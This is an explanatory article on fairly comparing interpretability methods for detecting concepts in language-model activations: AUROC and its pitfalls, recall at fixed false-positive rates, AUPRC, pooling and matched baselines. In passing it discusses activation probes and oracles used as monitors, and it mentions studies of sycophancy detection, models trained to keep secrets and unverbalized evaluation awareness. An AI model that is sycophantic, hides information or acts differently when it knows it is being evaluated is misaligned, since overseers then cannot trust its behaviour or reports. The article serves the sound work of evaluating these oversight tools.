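# Comparing interpretability methods fairly: AUROC, matched baselines and reporting standards

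## The methods and the task on which they are compared

A large language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Interpretability researchers study what activations represent, and often want to know whether they carry a given concept, meaning a yes-or-no property of a text, such as being in French, being false, or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A reliable way to detect concepts in activations would let developers check a model for things its output may not show.

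Researchers rank several families of interpretability methods by how well each one separates texts that have a concept from texts that lack it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, with ties counted as half. The rankings depend on how many labelled examples and how much tuning each method got, which layer and tokens it used, and which texts it was tested on. Papers often treat methods unequally in these choices or don't report them.

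### The task

The Golden Gate Bridge can serve as an example. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a direction for it inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used the bridge to illustrate their benchmark. An experimenter first collects texts and labels them positive if they mention the bridge and negative if they do not. The experimenter then runs every text through the model and stores the activations at some layer. The method under test gives each text a numerical score, and a high score is a prediction that the bridge is present. Finally, the experimenter compares the scores with the labels.

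The choice of negatives determines what such a test measures. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, a detector of people in general will pass, and if they are names of people who are not politicians, a detector of anything political will pass. In the bridge example, a detector of San Francisco would pass if the negatives were about cooking and tax law. Wu and colleagues therefore added hard negatives to their evaluation data. These are texts that use a related word in another sense, as a text about a dental bridge would.

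### Layers, tokens and pooling

Most of the methods below read the residual stream, the running sum of what all layers so far have written. A concept may be easy to read at one layer or token and hard at another. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to choose where to read before they trained anything. They ran a model on a prompt that ended in a true statement, copied single activations from that run into a run on a false statement, and recorded how far each copy moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were over the tokens of the fact itself, the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it, and the tokens where the answer forms. They then read the activations over the punctuation. Over the last word, activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" formed one cluster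 whether true or false.

A text has many tokens but only one yes-or-no label, so every comparison also needs a pooling rule, which reduces the many token values to one. The experimenter can pool the activations first and score the result, or score each token and pool the scores. The common rules are to take the last token, the mean or the maximum. Suppose a text of 200 tokens names the bridge once, and a detector gives 10 to that token and 0 to the rest. The maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.05. The last token's score is 0, and it would be higher only if the model had carried the information forward to that token. For a property of the whole text, such as its language, the mean loses much less information, while the maximum lets a single unusual token determine the result.

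Papers differ in which tokens they use and how they combine them, and some papers are inconsistent internally. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the last token in their main experiments. Wu and colleagues describe the rule as the maximum when they define the task but as the mean when they report results. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), one method uses the maximum over the whole sequence and another uses a single average over the model's reply, so the two methods are not applied to the same input.

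### The methods

| Method | Labelled examples of the concept | What it reads | What someone has to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Needed | Activations | One weight vector per concept |
| Difference-in-means | Needed | Activations | Two averages per concept |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | None to train it; some if labels pick the latent | Activations | A dictionary per model and layer, for all concepts |
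| SAE probe | Needed | Latents | The same dictionary, and a small classifier per concept |
| Activation oracle | None for a new concept | Activations and a question in words | A fine-tuned language model, for all concepts |
| Prompting | None | The text | A prompt; every text then costs a model call |
| Text-only classifier | Needed | The text | A word-count classifier per concept |

A linear probe, in its usual form of logistic regression, assigns to an activation h the probability

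p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that make the labels of the training texts most probable. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. It can overfit, though. An activation has so many entries that, with a hundred training texts, some w will nearly always separate them perfectly, even if a coin toss had decided the labels. Regularisation is the usual remedy: training also minimises a penalty on the weights. The L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, keeps them all small, and the L1 penalty, on the sum of their absolute values, pushes many of them to exactly zero. Fitting a probe costs little,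 and labels have become cheap where a language model can write the examples. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each of theirs.

Difference-in-means needs no search. It takes the average activation of the positives, μ⁺, and of the negatives, μ⁻, and scores a text by

s(h) = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) · h

Marks and Tegmark proposed difference-in-means as an alternative to logistic regression because logistic regression can point away from the concept. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The bridge adds t along the direction (1, 0), and talk of tourism, equally common in positives and negatives, adds f along (1, 1), so the activation is (t + f, f). The two class averages differ only along (1, 0), so difference-in-means finds the bridge's own direction, but its score is t + f, which includes noise from tourism. Logistic regression tilts towards (1, −1), where the score is t +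 f − f = t. This separates the texts better, but the direction is not the bridge's. If the test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts, Marks and Tegmark apply a similar tilt to difference-in-means by scoring with (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ C⁻¹ h, where C is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. This is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936, and it can rank the same texts differently from plain difference-in-means.

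A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations without any labels. Its encoder computes a value for each entry of a large dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The entries fᵢ(h) are the latents, eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent i, bᵢ and c are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Templeton and colleagues train their version to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, so most stay at zero. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent responds most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges, nearby attractions and other monuments.

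To use a latent as a detector, a researcher has to find the right one and take its value as the score. The researcher can choose it using descriptions of the latents written by a language model, or using labelled examples, in which case the method is no longer label-free. Wu and colleagues tried both. *Retrieval is Enough* takes its concepts from the descriptions of an autoencoder's own latents, so the right latent is known in advance, and it notes that this setting is favourable. Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, but one dictionary serves every concept at its layer, and most researchers can use public collections such as Gemma Scope instead of training their own.

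An SAE probe goes back to supervised training and changes only the input. Kantamneni and colleagues pass the training activations through the encoder, compute for each latent how far its average on the positives lies from its average on the negatives, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute gap:

top k of |mean of fᵢ over positives − mean of fᵢ over negatives|

They then fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those latents alone, with k at 16 or 128 in most experiments. They hypothesized that latents lie closer to human concepts than raw activations do, which should help when labels are few or noisy.

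Activation oracles come from a different line of work. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions in words about activations. The question arrives as ordinary text with placeholder tokens in front of it, and at each placeholder the method adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, early in the oracle's layers:

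h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer the vector came from. To detect the bridge, one would ask the oracle whether the text mentions it, yes or no, and compute a score from the probabilities of the two answers. *Retrieval is Enough* uses log p(Yes) − log p(No). The oracle needs no labelled examples of a new concept, but it has been trained on many labels for other concepts. Its roughly one million training examples include seven yes-or-no classification tasks, as well as questions about system prompts and the prediction of neighbouring tokens. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

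The last two methods don't use activations. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present in the text. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate its presence from 0 to 2. The same model had written the positive texts, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. Their text-only classifier splits each text at the spaces, counts the words and fits a regularised logistic regression to the counts. For the bridge, counting "Golden" and "Gate" is probably enough to identify most of the positive texts.

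### Training, validation and test sets

Training does not set the hyperparameters, such as the strength of the penalty, the number k of latents, the layer and the pooling rule. Researchers choose these by trying several configurations and comparing the scores. Comparing them on the training texts favours settings that help the method memorise those texts, while using the texts reserved for the final result inflates that result, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Researchers therefore fit weights on a training set, choose the configuration on a separate validation set, and report the result on a third set, the test set.

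Kantamneni and colleagues followed this order for each probe, and they warn that picking the best of many autoencoders by its test score could have misled them into seeing an advantage over the baselines. The procedure assumes that the validation texts resemble the test texts. That assumption failed when they deliberately corrupted labels or changed the language of the test texts, so in those cases they compared a single SAE probe with plain logistic regression. Methods with no weights to fit also have settings to choose. For their tests on models that keep a secret, Karvonen and colleagues did a small hyperparameter search by writing two questions by hand for each setting and keeping the one that did better on validation prompts.

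### Detecting and steering

Researchers can use many of these directions to steer the model as well as to read how strongly a concept such as the bridge is present. To steer, they add the direction to the activations and watch how the model behaves. Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude* (May 2024) describes turning up the bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, after which the model's responses began to focus on the bridge. Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that the concept is present whenever the latent is active from the claim that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour, and they treat each as needing its own evidence.

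A method that detects concepts well may not steer a model well. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by detection score instead of by description, the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means was about as accurate as logistic regression, but its directions had more effect on the model's output. The comparisons below cover only detection, so they don't show which methods steer best.

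### A short history

Probing began with image models. In 2016 Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to the layers of trained networks and compared them to thermometers, because they measure a network at many points without changing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Alain and Bengio used the probes to describe the network, not to choose between rival methods.

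By 2023, researchers were probing language models at a finer scale. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons, with k as low as 1, and looked for over 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders became popular at about the same time. Researchers mostly judged them by proxies such as reconstruction error, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses.

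In January 2025 Wu and colleagues wrote that no benchmark allowed direct comparison of the existing methods. In February Kantamneni and colleagues found few cases where autoencoders had helped with a practical task, each a single example with baselines of uneven rigour. Both groups ran their own comparisons, Wu's across 500 concepts with synthetic texts and Kantamneni's across 113 existing datasets. In December 2025 Karvonen and colleagues compared activation oracles with earlier methods on four auditing tasks, most of which involve recovering something that fine-tuning has put into a model. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses both autoencoder latents and activation oracles as baselines for concept detection, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares linear probes, activation oracles and another readout, J-Lens, at eleven token positions.

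## What AUROC measures and what it hides

A detector flags a text when its score passes a threshold, but the methods described above use different scales, so they can't share a threshold. A linear probe gives a probability between 0 and 1, difference-in-means can give any number, and a sparse autoencoder latent gives zero on most texts. AUROC avoids the choice by using every threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. However, it gives thresholds nobody would use as much weight as the ones that matter.

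### The curve and the area under it

At a given threshold, recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positive texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative texts that it flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. AUROC is the area under that curve.

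Suppose three texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge and three do not. A detector gives the positives 9, 7 and 4, and the negatives 8, 3 and 1. Lowering the threshold adds one text at a time:

| Threshold | Text added | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 8 | negative | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | positive | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | positive | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 2/3 |
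| 1 | negative | 1 | 1 |

The curve is a staircase that goes up by 1/3 for every positive and right by 1/3 for every negative. The area under it therefore consists of three columns, one for each negative. Each column is 1/3 wide, and its height is the share of positives that score above that negative. Only one positive beats the negative at 8, while all three beat the negatives at 3 and 1, so the area is

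1/3 × (1/3 + 1 + 1) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

The same area can be found by counting pairs of one positive and one negative. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positive at 9 scores above all three negatives, and the positives at 7 and 4 each score above two, so seven of the nine pairs are in the right order. The two results agree because each column counts the correct pairs for one negative. With n⁺ positives and n⁻ negatives, a column has width 1/n⁻ and height (positives above that negative)/n⁺, so the columns add up to the number of correct pairs divided by n⁺n⁻. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note that this is the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, long used to test whether one group tends to score higher than another.

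The curve also explains why ties count as half. If a positive and a negative have the same score, no threshold separates them, and the curve goes up and right in a single diagonal step, which cuts the rectangle in half:

AUROC = (W + ½T) / (n⁺n⁻)

where W is the number of pairs in which the positive scores higher and T is the number of ties. The straight line is legitimate because, as Davis and Goadrich point out, tossing a weighted coin between two thresholds achieves any point on the line between them.

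AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change it. A researcher can therefore compare a probe with a latent without first putting their scores on a common scale. The ratio of positives to negatives doesn't affect AUROC either. If every negative in the example appeared ten times, 70 of the 90 pairs would be correct, which is the same fraction as before.

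### Accuracy depends on one threshold

Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly at one threshold, so a badly placed threshold can make an informative score look useless. In March 2026, Arya Jakkli and colleagues reported that activation oracles did little better than chance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reexamined this result and found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 at detecting sycophancy from a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning).

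The difference arose because oracles built on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, often answered "No" regardless of the question. The gap between their scores for "Yes" and "No" still carried a strong signal. For example, suppose log p(Yes) − log p(No) is −1, −2 and −3 on three positives and −2.5, −4 and −5 on three negatives. All six values are below zero, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right on three of the six texts. Yet the positive has the higher value in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, and a threshold of −3.5 would classify five of the six texts correctly.

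Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC as the default for yes-or-no questions, and report that it varied much less than accuracy when they reworded the question. That is good advice for comparing how much different methods can extract from activations. But an auditor who only reads the oracle's answers gets the accuracy of 0.50. To do better, the auditor needs the token probabilities and a way to set the threshold. Setting it usually requires labelled examples of the new concept, and one of the oracle's main attractions was that it could work without them.

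### Sparse scores and ties

A sparse autoencoder latent has the opposite problem, because its natural threshold is very good and AUROC gives it little credit. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of the positives and on none of the negatives. The active positives beat every negative, and the other 60% tie with every negative at zero:

AUROC = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.70

More generally, if a latent is scored only as on or off, and it is active on a fraction a of positives and a fraction b of negatives, its AUROC is ½ + (a − b)/2.

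Compare this with a dense score, one that takes a different value on every text. Suppose its values follow a normal distribution on the positives and another on the negatives, with equal variance and means d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

recall at false-positive rate α = Φ(d − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a share α of the negatives exceeds, measured in standard deviations from their mean. An AUROC of 0.90 requires d ≈ 1.81. At a false-positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so recall is Φ(−0.51), or about 30%. The latent has a much lower AUROC and catches 40% with no false positives at all.

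| False-positive rate | Recall of the latent (AUROC 0.70) | Recall of the dense score (AUROC 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 10% |
| 1% | 41% | 30% |
| 2% | 41% | 40% |
| 5% | 43% | 57% |
| 10% | 46% | 70% |

The latent's recall rises above 40% only because the table assumes that the user flags some of the texts where the latent doesn't fire at random. The two curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 2%. The dense score has the higher AUROC, but someone who needs a detector that almost never flags a text wrongly should choose the latent. The dense score is the better choice for someone who can review one text in ten.

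A program that ignores ties when it sorts the texts will order those on which the latent is zero by their position in the file. The latent in this example would then appear to have an AUROC of 1.00 if the positives were listed first, and 0.40 if the negatives were. Coarse ratings also produce ties. If a prompted language model answers only 0, 1 or 2, many pairs tie, and the model gets half credit for distinctions it might have made on a finer scale. For a latent, a researcher can break the ties by using the encoder's value before ReLU sets it to zero, but this turns the method under test into a dense detector, and its AUROC no longer describes the latent as people normally use it.

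### Scores below one half

Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A detector with an AUROC well below 0.5 contains information about the concept, but it ranks the texts backwards. Multiplying all its scores by −1 reverses the order of every pair and turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*.

Methods that learn from both classes, such as difference-in-means, rarely have this problem on data like their training data, because the labels fix the sign. Unsupervised methods don't use labels, so the sign is arbitrary. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the line along which activations vary most but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive. The same is true of linear artificial tomography, which applies PCA to the differences between randomly paired activations. Wu and colleagues tested both methods in AxBench. When the sign is arbitrary, an average over concepts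 can be very misleading. A method that scores 0.9 on half the concepts and 0.1 on the other half averages 0.5, the same as random numbers, although flipping the sign for the low-scoring concepts would raise the average to 0.9.

Input-times-gradient had the lowest mean AUROC in AxBench, at 0.246, and scored below 0.5 at all four combinations of model and layer. The method trains a small classifier on labelled examples, measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to each token's activation, and adds up the absolute values of those responses. Taking absolute values hides whether a token counted for or against the concept, so a large score need not mean that the concept is present.

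With its sign flipped, input-times-gradient would have a mean AUROC of 0.754, above the plain sparse autoencoder's 0.695, and would lead at each of the four combinations. Using one flip for all 500 concepts requires one bit of label information, which is negligible next to the labelled examples on which the method already trains its classifier. Its last place in the table therefore reflects a sign convention more than a lack of signal. Input-times-gradient would still depend on labelled examples, which the autoencoder did not use here, so its lead would not show that a label-free method had beaten the autoencoder.

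Choosing the sign separately for each concept is a bigger problem, particularly if the researcher does it on the test set. No method can then score below 0.5, and with 36 positives and 36 negatives per concept, even random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.55. Choosing the sign on validation data avoids this inflation.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A monitor that checks every conversation has to keep false alarms rare, so its users mostly care about the far left of the ROC curve. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reported recall at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC. Their probes were meant to detect interactions with a model, such as requests for medical or investment advice, that might lead to significant harm.

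They trained probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using texts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the six pooling rules they tried, the best were the plain mean and two averages that weight some tokens more than others. They compared the probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama and Gemma families. They fine-tuned four of the smaller models on the synthetic texts and also prompted the models without further training. They calculated each prompted model's score for a text from the likelihoods of two possible continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes.

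The test texts came from six other datasets, including medical transcripts, tool-use dialogues and red-teaming prompts, which are attempts to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those it labelled ambiguous. They then balanced each dataset so that half of its texts were high-stakes. They also labelled some texts by hand, and their labels agreed well with GPT-4o's.

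The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the computation, provided the monitored model had already produced the activations. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts, against 55% for the best language-model baseline. The probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on mean AUROC but had lower recall at that false-positive rate, so the reversal in the table above also happens with real detectors.

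Even these recall figures look better on a balanced test set than they would in use. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive. If a share π of all texts is positive, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

On a balanced set, both detectors have a precision of about 98%. Now suppose that 1% of cases are positive, so that 10,000 texts contain 100 positives and 9,900 negatives:

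| Detector | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| Best language-model baseline | 55 | 99 | 36% |

About two in three alarms would be false with either detector. Real traffic would also include ambiguous texts like those McKenzie and colleagues removed, which would probably make the problem worse. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They propose using a probe as a low-compute first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. A first filter can work with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where the probes' recall is much higher. For that use, a measure that covers the middle of the curve is more informative than recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

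Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also needs many negatives. The smallest of the six test sets has 86 texts, 43 of them negative, so a 1% limit allows no false positives. The threshold must lie above every negative, and a single odd or mislabelled text can determine the result. The largest set has 1,492 negatives, so the same limit allows 14 false positives. AUROC uses every pair of positive and negative texts and is much steadier on small test sets, which is one good reason for its popularity.

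### Precision-recall measures

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because precision depends on how rare positives are. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area under it is called AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich explain that when there are many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate but lowers precision a lot.

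In a constructed example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and the other 0.875, so the second scores better on AUROC. But the first ranks over half of the positives very high, and its AUPRC is 0.514, against 0.038 for the second. The sparse latent and the dense score follow the same pattern. If 1% of texts are positive, the latent's AUPRC is about 0.42 and the dense score's is about 0.20.

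AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can rank two detectors in opposite orders only if the detectors' ROC curves cross, which a plot would show. This follows from Davis and Goadrich's proof that one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is also at least as high everywhere.

Sparse latents also make it easy to compute AUPRC wrongly. Straight lines can join the points on a ROC curve but not those on a precision-recall curve, because precision falls steeply as soon as the user starts to flag silent texts. For the latent above, a straight line from its last useful point to the end of the curve would give an area of 0.70 instead of 0.42. Davis and Goadrich find a far larger error in a case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the correct area is 0.031 and the straight-line area is 0.50.

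The case against AUPRC comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They rewrite both measures as averages over thresholds t placed at the scores of the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / q(t)

Here FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and q(t) is the share of all texts that score above t. Because q(t) is small at high thresholds, AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. For example, suppose four texts are ranked, from highest to lowest score, as negative, positive, negative, positive. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises AUROC from 0.25 to 0.50. Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if the top two are swapped, but only to 0.58 if the bottom two are.

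McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, not on class imbalance alone. They recommend AUROC when a comparison has no particular use in mind, or when missing a positive is the main danger, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as in choosing molecules for lab experiments. In a search of over 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance, 167 of them without a supporting citation. Davis and Goadrich had made the narrower original argument that the precision-recall curve is more informative on skewed data, which doesn't imply that its area is the better single number for choosing a model.

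Optimising AUPRC can also favour groups with a higher share of positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to improve either AUROC or AUPRC. Optimising AUROC improved both groups about equally, while optimising AUPRC favoured the group with more positives and in one version made the other group worse. Their tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar shares of positives, and a clearer effect where the shares differed more. A concept detector could have the same problem if the concept were much more common in English texts than in French ones.

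Another practical weakness of AUPRC for interpretability comparisons is that it depends on π, the share of positives in the test set. Random scores have an AUPRC of about π, so 0.50 is no better than chance on a balanced set but impressive when positives are rare. Reporting AUPRC on a balanced set therefore doesn't account for how rare a concept is in real text. A ROC curve, by contrast, gives the precision for any π through the formula above, as long as the positives and negatives are typical of their kind.

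Some rankings change little when the measure changes. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%, and compared the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The order was broadly the same as on the balanced set, though linear artificial tomography and PCA got substantially worse. The autoencoders still did poorly despite their sparse scores, so the latents in AxBench evidently did not behave like the ideal latent above, which never fires on a negative. F1 needs a threshold, and Wu and colleagues chose the one that maximised F1 for each method, so these values come from better thresholds than a user would normally find.

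### Hand's objection

Another criticism applies whether or not positives are rare. Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC has a more serious problem than the familiar one that it can mislead when ROC curves cross.

A user who deploys a detector has to decide how bad a missed positive is relative to a false alarm, and the best threshold depends on that ratio. If the ratio is unknown, a reasonable summary is the detector's average loss over a range of possible ratios. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but that the weight on each ratio depends on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUROC then amounts to assuming a different distribution of ratios for each, although the distribution should depend on the application and be the same for both. Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes one distribution for all detectors.

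Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the difficulty comes from assuming the user always finds the best threshold. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn text, AUROC is again linearly related to expected loss, and the weights no longer depend on the detector.

Both sides can be right, because they make different assumptions about how people set thresholds. Under either argument, AUROC is still the chance of ranking a positive above a negative. That is enough to support a claim that activations at some layer contain information about a concept. To claim that one monitor is better to deploy than another, researchers have to judge how harmful false positives are compared with missed positives, and a limit on the false-positive rate is a simple way to express that judgment.

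### Ceiling effects

On easy concepts, nearly every method has an AUROC close to 1, so differences that matter can be very small in AUROC. Going from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the share of misordered pairs. If the scores for positive and negative examples follow normal distributions with equal variance, it also raises recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 58% to 71%. In a table with two decimal places, the change might look like a rounding difference.

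Including easy concepts in an average also makes the difference between methods look smaller. Suppose two methods both score 0.99 on 80 concepts, and on 20 harder ones the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.80. Their averages are 0.972 and 0.952, a difference of only 0.02, even though they differ by 0.10 on the harder concepts.

Wrong labels can keep even a perfect detector's AUROC below 1. If a random 3% of the labels in each class are wrong, its expected AUROC is 0.97, because it ranks the mislabelled texts by what they really contain. Differences between methods close to that level may reflect labelling errors more than the quality of the methods. A method that has learned to repeat the labeller's mistakes could even outscore a perfect detector, which could plausibly happen when the same language model labels both the training and the test texts. Using harder negatives helps when a concept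 is easy to detect, but doesn't correct wrong labels.

### Averaging over concepts and pooling the scores

Comparisons usually cover many concepts, and there are two ways to summarize them in one number. One is to compute AUROC for each concept and average the results, as Wu and colleagues did. The other is to pool the scores for all concepts and compute a single AUROC. Pooling also compares positives for one concept with negatives for another, so the result depends on whether the scores for different concepts are on the same scale.

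Suppose a bridge detector scores its positives 12 and 11 and its negatives 10 and 9, while a detector of French scores its positives 3 and 2 and its negatives 1 and 0. Each has an AUROC of 1. When the scores are pooled, the French positives fall below the bridge negatives, so only 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Pooling therefore penalizes methods such as difference-in-means, where each concept has its own direction and scale, more than it penalizes a prompted model that rates every concept from 0 to 2.

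Pooling can also inflate a result. Suppose two concepts have equally many test texts, and 90% of the texts are positive for the first concept and 10% for the second. A detector that gives every text a score of 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second has an AUROC of 0.5 on each, because all the texts for a given concept get the same score. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, only because it gives higher scores to the concept with more positives. The same can happen when a researcher pools several datasets for a single concept.

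A pooled AUROC is appropriate if one threshold must serve all concepts. If each concept can have its own threshold, the average of the per-concept AUROCs is the better choice, though it doesn't show how much results vary between concepts. McKenzie and colleagues balanced each of their six datasets and averaged the AUROCs, so differences in the share of high-stakes texts could not inflate their result. But the average doesn't show that, compared with the language-model baselines, their probes did unusually well on the red-teaming prompts and unusually badly on the mental-health texts.

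## What makes a baseline matched

A comparison can be unfair even when it uses a good measure. A probe trained on a thousand labelled texts will usually beat one trained on ten, whether researchers score them by AUROC or by recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but that doesn't show which kind of probe is better. Researchers therefore need a matched baseline, one that gets the same resources as the method under test except for the one thing the claim is about. The definition refers to the claim because the same comparison can be fair for one conclusion and unfair for another.

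### Two claims

The tool claim is that a method is the better choice for a practical task, such as flagging dangerous requests. Practitioners use whatever works best, so the method and its baseline should each be set up as well as a practitioner's resources allow. If one works best with the mean over tokens and the other with the maximum, the comparison should use the mean for the first and the maximum for the second.

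The representation claim is that one way of expressing a model's state, such as an SAE's latents, represents the concept more cleanly than another, such as the raw activation. To support it, researchers have to use the same labels, layer, tokens, pooling rule and classifier for both, so that only the representation can explain a difference in scores.

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their main test, the "quiver of arrows", for the tool claim. They imagine a practitioner who has five kinds of classifier for raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and picks the one with the best validation AUROC for each dataset. They then add SAE probes to the set, repeat the choice, and check whether the test AUROC rises. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. This is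 good evidence that SAE probes would not have helped the practitioner, but weaker evidence about the latents, because the raw activations had five kinds of classifier and the latents had one.

The two claims conflict more sharply in the experiments on whole texts. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed a baseline. The probes used the maximum of each latent over all the tokens of a text, and the baseline used the maximum of each entry of the raw activation. This baseline is a reasonable match for the representation claim, since it uses the same tokens and pooling rule. But a single entry of a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum isn't very informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly. The comparison is unfair for the tool claim because a practitioner would not choose this baseline.

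They then compared SAE probes with other baselines:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and maximum | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

The 19.6% comes from a comparison that is unfair for either claim, because the SAE probe uses the whole text and the baseline uses only one token. The 8.7% comes from a fair test of the tool claim, in which the attention-pooled baseline learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them. This test is unfair to the SAE for the representation claim, because the baseline learns its pooling from the labels while the SAE probe has to use a fixed rule. The percentages are also coarse, since they are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives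 the sample size as 60.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for steering in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. In a benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The raw version used layer 20 and the SAE version used layer 25, each chosen from a different set of layers. They conclude that the raw pipeline did better with the layers selected, but that the difference can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

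### What researchers can match

| Resource | For the tool claim | For the representation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | As many as the user could realistically collect | The same examples |
| Tuning | Enough for each method to do its best | The same classifier and number of configurations |
| Layer and tokens | Each method's best, chosen on validation data | The same activations |
| Computing cost | Within the user's budget | Matters only if it brings in extra data |
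| Knowledge of the concept | Whatever the user knows | The same on both sides |
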